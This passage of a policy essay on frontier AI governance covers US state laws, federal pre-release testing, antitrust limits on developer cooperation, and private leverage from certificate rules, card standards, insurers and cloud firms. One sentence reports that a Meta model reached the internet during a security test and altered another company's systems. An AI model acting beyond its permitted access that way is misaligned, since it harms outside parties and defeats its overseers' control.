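A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the American penalties alone are unlikely to deter a large developer. A public finding that the developer broke its own safety rules could still drive customers away. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, makes the more basic criticism that none of the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

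OpenAI wants to turn these laws into a national standard. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress adopt their main provisions and then override state laws on the subject, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, hoped that similar laws in several states would create a de facto standard for Congress to ratify. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. A leading firm can thus stay out of an industry consortium and still work hard to shape a standard it expects to become law.

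OpenAI's plan would also require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before a model's release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it before testing was finished if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute also warns that Congress could abolish the state laws immediately, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop.

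### Testing before release in the United States

CAISI, originally the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Both companies took part voluntarily. The government went further on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order called for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period in which officials could examine a model before its release. Another firm, Alston & Bird, stresses that the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. A separate draft order, for an industry regulator, stalled later that summer.

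高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take offline two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

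On 4 August officials showed a testing framework to representatives of more than ten companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the government would have 30 days to review a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework did not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would store the model securely, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials wanted to test versions as close as possible to the final product. Such tests would better reflect what customers would receive, but would leave less time to fix a serious problem.

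The framework put no single agency in charge, not even CAISI, and companies that officials had not invited did not know what was in it. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, but not the rules on which companies must take part or how they can appeal. The SEC's threat to intervene had a similar purpose to the threat of export controls, but brokers could read the rules.

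The government at first left open-weight models out, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering covering such models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to include them once they reached the frontier (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, 2026).

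One argument for the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. This argument is weak because a test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures what the model can do, which is useful to know whether or not the safeguards survive. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives a different reply, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by retraining them. This understates the difference, because a closed developer can cut off a customer who does so.

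MacCarthy's better example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet by mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the exemption would have spared that version from review. A developer could then have avoided the government's tests by publishing its model's weights, which it could not later withdraw.

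He also thinks the United States could enforce a ban on an open model that failed testing, because American companies run many of the websites and cloud services people use to get and run such models. A ban would affect most businesses but do much less to stop a skilled attacker with a private copy, so testing a model before publication is more useful than banning it afterwards.

### Whether antitrust law keeps rivals apart

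Governments may also discourage cooperation without meaning to. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that uncertainty about which approach a court would take may deter AI developers from working together on safety. Anthropic asked the government for guidance on the subject in 2024.

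Competitors can use safety cooperation as a cover for doing less. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car manufacturers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay pollution-control equipment. They had allegedly agreed that none would install new devices before the others. The companies settled without admitting this. An antitrust exemption for every agreement labelled as safety work would have protected theirs.

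An agreed pause is the form of cooperation between AI developers that carries the most antitrust risk. Felstead considers four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little antitrust risk. If several developers sign a contract to pause whenever one company's model fails a test, a court could treat the contract as an illegal restriction of output. Using the same independent auditor would strengthen their defence, but one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work. Developers that pause because a law requires it do not break antitrust law.

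Existing antitrust law gives standards bodies limited protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research and to the work of standards organisations. If the participants notify the government in advance, successful plaintiffs can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a standards organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. A body run by three developers might not qualify. Even if it did, the Act's definition of a standards organisation excludes participating companies, so the developers would need to rely on the separate provisions for joint ventures.

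Those provisions cover joint tests and research sharing, but not agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so a promise to delay a release would probably fall outside them. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with a transparent process that outsiders could review. He also favours an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, like the one Congress created in 2015 for cybersecurity threats.

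Federal agencies could offer guidance faster than Congress could change the law. Their old guidelines presumed that some collaborations were safe, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of a market, but the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Leading AI developers would have struggled to stay within that limit anyway. A company can still ask the Justice Department how it would view a plan, though a favourable answer would not stop a competitor or customer from suing.

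Fear of antitrust law does not explain well why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of NVIDIA's alliance. Exchanging incident reports is one of the less legally risky things competitors can do, and all three already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead himself thinks most such work would survive a court challenge.

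Antitrust law better explains why developers have not signed a contract to slow down together, although they also have obvious commercial reasons not to. A body supervised by the government would have an advantage here. Courts have held that securities law overrides antitrust law where the two clearly conflict, which gives brokers some protection when they follow SEC-approved rules. Congress could give an AI body similar protection, but three companies cannot create it by agreement.

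## What happened when buyers, insurers and platforms stepped in

Companies can turn away a supplier or refuse to insure a factory without a new law. Home Depot's announcement of what it would stop buying changed how American timber companies certified their wood. In website security, one strong firm imposed a stricter rule after a consortium had voted it down. Whether a private company can change a holdout's behavior depends on how badly the holdout needs what the company controls, and on what the company would lose by carrying out its threat.

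### Website certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties its web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate issuer signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. The visitor sees a warning if the certificate has expired or its issuer isn't on the browser's list of approved issuers.

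A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued. A company that sells its web address may therefore still hold a working certificate for it. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days, and an issuer could rely on a check of the applicant that was up to 825 days old, so a bad check could have effects for about four and a half years.

Certificate issuers and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of votes from companies whose software relies on certificates, mainly browser makers. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of certificates to 398 days. All seven software companies voted in favour, but the issuers voted 20 to 11 against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019).

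The issuers' customers would have had to do most of the extra work. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why the issuer Entrust voted no. He complained that the supporters had offered no comprehensive security analysis, and reported that 81% of the customers who answered a survey by DigiCert, another issuer, opposed the change. About 70% could not replace certificates automatically, so their staff would have had to do it by hand twice as often. Let's Encrypt, whose free certificates already lasted only 90 days, supported the proposal.

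Apple announced at the group's next February meeting that it would enforce the limit itself, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020*. Its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 that lasted longer than 398 days. The Next Web reported in *Safari will soon reject any HTTPS certificate* (2020) that Safari users visiting a site with such a certificate would see a privacy warning. Apple could also punish the issuer, even by removing it from the approved list, according to a message in CA/Browser Forum's *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*.

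Safari had about 18% of the browser market, but Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, thought this was enough for Apple to impose the change alone. An online shop won't buy a certificate that frightens away almost one visitor in five. Other browser makers had little reason to resist, since they had voted for the same limit. Google supported Apple at the meeting. Clint Wilson posted Apple's notice, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), to a Mozilla mailing list. In the discussion that followed, Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla wrote that she would have preferred an agreement in the forum, but that "the ball is already rolling". On DigiCert's website, Coclin (2020) described Apple's decision as unilateral in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*.

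In July 2020 the forum voted to write the browser makers' separate requirements into its own standard, and seven issuers that had opposed the 398-day limit in 2019 voted yes. They hadn't necessarily changed their minds about certificate lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) covered several other rules, and one common standard was easier to follow than a different list for each browser.

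| Vote | Issuers: yes, no, abstained | Software companies: yes, no, abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: limit of 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | rejected |
| 2020: browser makers' rules, including 398 days | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | passed |
| 2025: gradual cut to 47 days | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | passed |

Apple proposed an even larger cut in certificate lifetimes, and in 2025 no issuer voted against it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a timetable that ends with a 47-day limit in March 2029. The first reduction took effect on 15 March 2026, according to Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates*. The issuers may have accepted the cut because more customers could now replace certificates automatically, or because they had learned that the browser makers could act without them.

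Apple acted alone because it wanted a stricter rule than the consortium did, which is the opposite of the usual worry about strong firms acting alone. Requiring broad agreement would have kept the weaker rule in place. A leading AI developer or cloud company could likewise raise a standard without waiting for its rivals.

Apple's position was unusually favourable, though, because website owners bore most of the burden and the rule was easy to check. Each certificate contains its start and end dates, and public logs let outsiders look for violations. In *GoDaddy*, Sleevi reported the issuer GoDaddy for breaking the new limit, citing the certificates themselves as evidence. Nobody can check an AI developer's testing for dangerous capabilities so easily. Even in Apple's case, the size of the benefit is uncertain, since none of the three ballots estimated how many attacks the change would prevent.

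### Card payments

Visa and MasterCard once had separate security programmes for shops that accepted their cards. They aligned these into a single standard, PCI DSS, according to PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012). The council, which the card networks founded in 2006, maintains the standard. PCI DSS includes rules on encrypting card numbers, restricting access to them and testing networks for weaknesses.

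A shop can be bound by the council's rules without being a member. The shop has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments, and the bank's contract with Visa makes the bank responsible for the shop's compliance. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* shows that this arrangement still applies. In a bulletin on payment software, Visa (2007) told banks not to accept new merchants that used programs known to store forbidden data, so that a shop couldn't avoid the rules by changing banks.

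Visa gave its largest American merchants until 30 September 2007 to comply. It then fined banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not complied and $5,000 for each mid-sized one, according to SC Media. eWeek reported that compliance among the largest merchants rose from 18% in May 2006 to 40% in July 2007. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) reports that it reached 65% by late October and 77% by the end of the year. The threat of fines probably helped, since so much of the increase came around the deadline.

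The official figures overstated compliance. Schuman found that Visa had left out 38 of the 364 largest merchants and 302 of the 1,011 mid-sized ones after giving them more time to comply. If none of these merchants had complied, the true rate was about 69% for the largest merchants and 43%, rather than the official 62%, for the mid-sized ones. The official rate for mid-sized merchants rose to 78% in the next three months, according to American Banker's *Percentage Of Compliant Merchants Increased In 1st Quarter*.

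Many companies that pass the annual assessment let some of their protections lapse before the next one. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* covers interim checks on organisations, nearly all of which had passed before. The share with every required protection in place fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2023. These figures make the decline look worse than it was, because companies were also preparing for a new version of the standard in 2023, and on average they lacked only 4.5% of the required protections, though a thief may need only one gap. Organisations did worst on regular security testing, where fewer than half met every requirement.

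The inspections themselves can be poor. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested six PCI scanning services on a purpose-built shopping site that could be given any of 35 vulnerabilities. None of the services fully followed the official guidelines, and merchants could get certificates while serious faults remained. The study also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

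Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, attribute the weak enforcement to a conflict of interest. Banks earn money from the merchants they are supposed to discipline and may lose a customer if they are strict. Park and Hastings also argue that laws with heavier penalties achieve better compliance, but this comparison is weak because they estimated compliance with American health privacy law and Europe's data protection law from the number of penalties. They treated fewer penalties as a sign of better compliance, when fewer penalties could also mean that regulators rarely punish violations.

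It is also hard to tell how many thefts the standard prevented. Verizon found that none of the breached organisations it investigated was fully compliant at the time, according to Information Security Buzz. But nearly half of the organisations in its 2016 interim checks weren't fully compliant either, and investigators have more reason to look for a fault after a theft. A survey of payment processors, reported by Digital Transactions, found that 119 of 1.14 million merchants had a breach in a year. Only two respondents said they had been fined, at an average of $18,500 per incident.

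The card networks got large merchants to adopt a standard quickly, but had less success making them follow it every day. They could have threatened to stop a retailer from accepting cards, but carrying out the threat would have cost the networks and the bank their fees. Apple, by contrast, lost almost nothing by rejecting a certificate, because the website could get one that expired sooner.

### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

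Insurers pay for damage, so they have a direct reason to care about safety, but they don't always reward it. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill less likely to burn down. His insurer refused, so he and other mill owners formed a mutual insurance company, owned by its customers. It inspected mills and accepted only careful owners, so its members had fewer fires to pay for.

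Electric wiring brought a new hazard. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, set up a testing laboratory the next year with support from fire insurers. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. If a product submitted to UL meets its standard, the manufacturer may put the UL mark on it. UL's inspectors later visit the factory to check that the products leaving it match the one UL tested.

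Manufacturers didn't have to join anything, but products without the UL mark became difficult to sell. Insurers wanted certified equipment in the buildings they covered, and building inspectors and shops also came to rely on the mark. A manufacturer that went without it lost customers even if it didn't care what insurers thought. Manufacturers paid for the tests, which gave UL some reason to please them, but insurers would lose money if UL approved dangerous products.

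This worked partly because fires were common. Insurers could learn from thousands of claims which equipment was dangerous, and UL could set a sample on fire to see what happened. Insurers have no comparable record of disasters caused by advanced AI, and passing a laboratory test may be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had to deal with a much rarer kind of accident. American electricity companies set it up in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Every company that operated a nuclear plant joined.

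Joseph Rees explained why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another serious accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant, however well it was run. This is an extreme form of the shared reputation problem, since no company could hope to convince people that only its rivals' reactors were dangerous.

INPO sends teams, including staff from other electricity companies, to inspect each plant and rate it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at an annual meeting. A poor rating is embarrassing there and can also raise the company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to INPO. Under federal law, the owner of every reactor may have to contribute more than $100 million towards the damage from a severe accident at another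 owner's plant.

Pressure from other companies was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting the changes it wanted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's managers had still not dealt with the problem, and its top executives left in 1988.

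Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there were no non-members for comparison. INPO and the government also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

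It was easier for electricity companies to help one another than it would be for AI developers. In INPO's early years, most utilities had a local monopoly and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. Their engineers could show another company how to run its reactor better without helping it win business. But an AI developer that inspected a rival's unreleased model could learn things worth billions of dollars.

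### What business customers ask of AI developers

Large business customers have some power over AI developers because they can often switch to another company's model. So far, they have used that power mainly to protect themselves. By 2025 the leading developers promised in their standard business terms not to train models on customers' data by default and to defend customers against some copyright claims. A customer such as a bank has much less reason to pay extra for safety measures that protect other people, such as making a model less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

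Some buyers also ask for certificates. Microsoft requires some suppliers of AI for sensitive uses to be certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. But ISO 42001 is a management standard like ISO 14001, so passing its audit doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

A powerful customer can also push for fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

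### Clouds and chips

Cloud companies can decide which models to sell and on what terms. In 2025 Microsoft reportedly found serious problems when it tested xAI's Grok 4, and at first offered the model to only a few customers. That September it released Grok 4 more widely, with Microsoft's content filters on by default. This resembles Apple's rule for certificates, except that xAI could still sell the model directly and had its own data centres, so Microsoft could make Grok safer only for its own customers.

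Cutting off a developer's computing power would be a much stronger measure, but the companies that could do it often own part of the developer. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Google also competes with it. A cloud company that stopped serving one of these developers would lose revenue and damage its own investment. If it cut off a rival, regulators might suspect that safety was an excuse.

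The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included an unusual outside check. If OpenAI declared that it had developed artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can match people at most valuable work, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. The declaration would affect payments between the companies, so neither could safely leave the judgement to the other. They could use the same method for safety by making a payment or a release depend on an independent tester's findings.

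NVIDIA has the most obvious leverage over the firms missing from its alliance, because they need so many chips. It could, for example, offer earlier deliveries to developers that joined the incident-reporting scheme. But Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so this pressure could lose NVIDIA sales and bring an antitrust case. In November 2025 NVIDIA also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on NVIDIA's chips.

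### Insurers and investors

Many insurers have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk has no reason to inspect it, so insurers that exclude AI give up the influence that fire insurers had. The exclusions may still make companies more careful, or lead them to buy special cover that comes with conditions.

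A few insurers offer such cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and regular tests for AI agents. This is close to the original idea behind UL. But these products are mainly for companies that build or use particular applications, and they mostly cover ordinary failures such as wrong answers and leaked data.

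Frontier developers can cause losses far beyond what they can insure. By late 2025, OpenAI had reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million expects to lose only $300,000 a year from this risk, so it can offer little discount for preventing it.

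Investors have shown that they can make a developer change. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. SoftBank's condition was about ownership and profits rather than safety. An investor that asked for a costly delay to a model would reduce the value of its own shares, at least in the short term.

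Insurance could do more if several AI developers adopted an arrangement like the nuclear industry's, with each agreeing to pay part of the damage caused by any of them. Google would then have a financial reason to ask how thoroughly OpenAI had tested a model, and the incident reports that both new AI bodies want to collect would help the group set its premiums. A developer such as SpaceXAI could still stay out to avoid paying for its rivals' mistakes, unless its customers or the law required proof of insurance.
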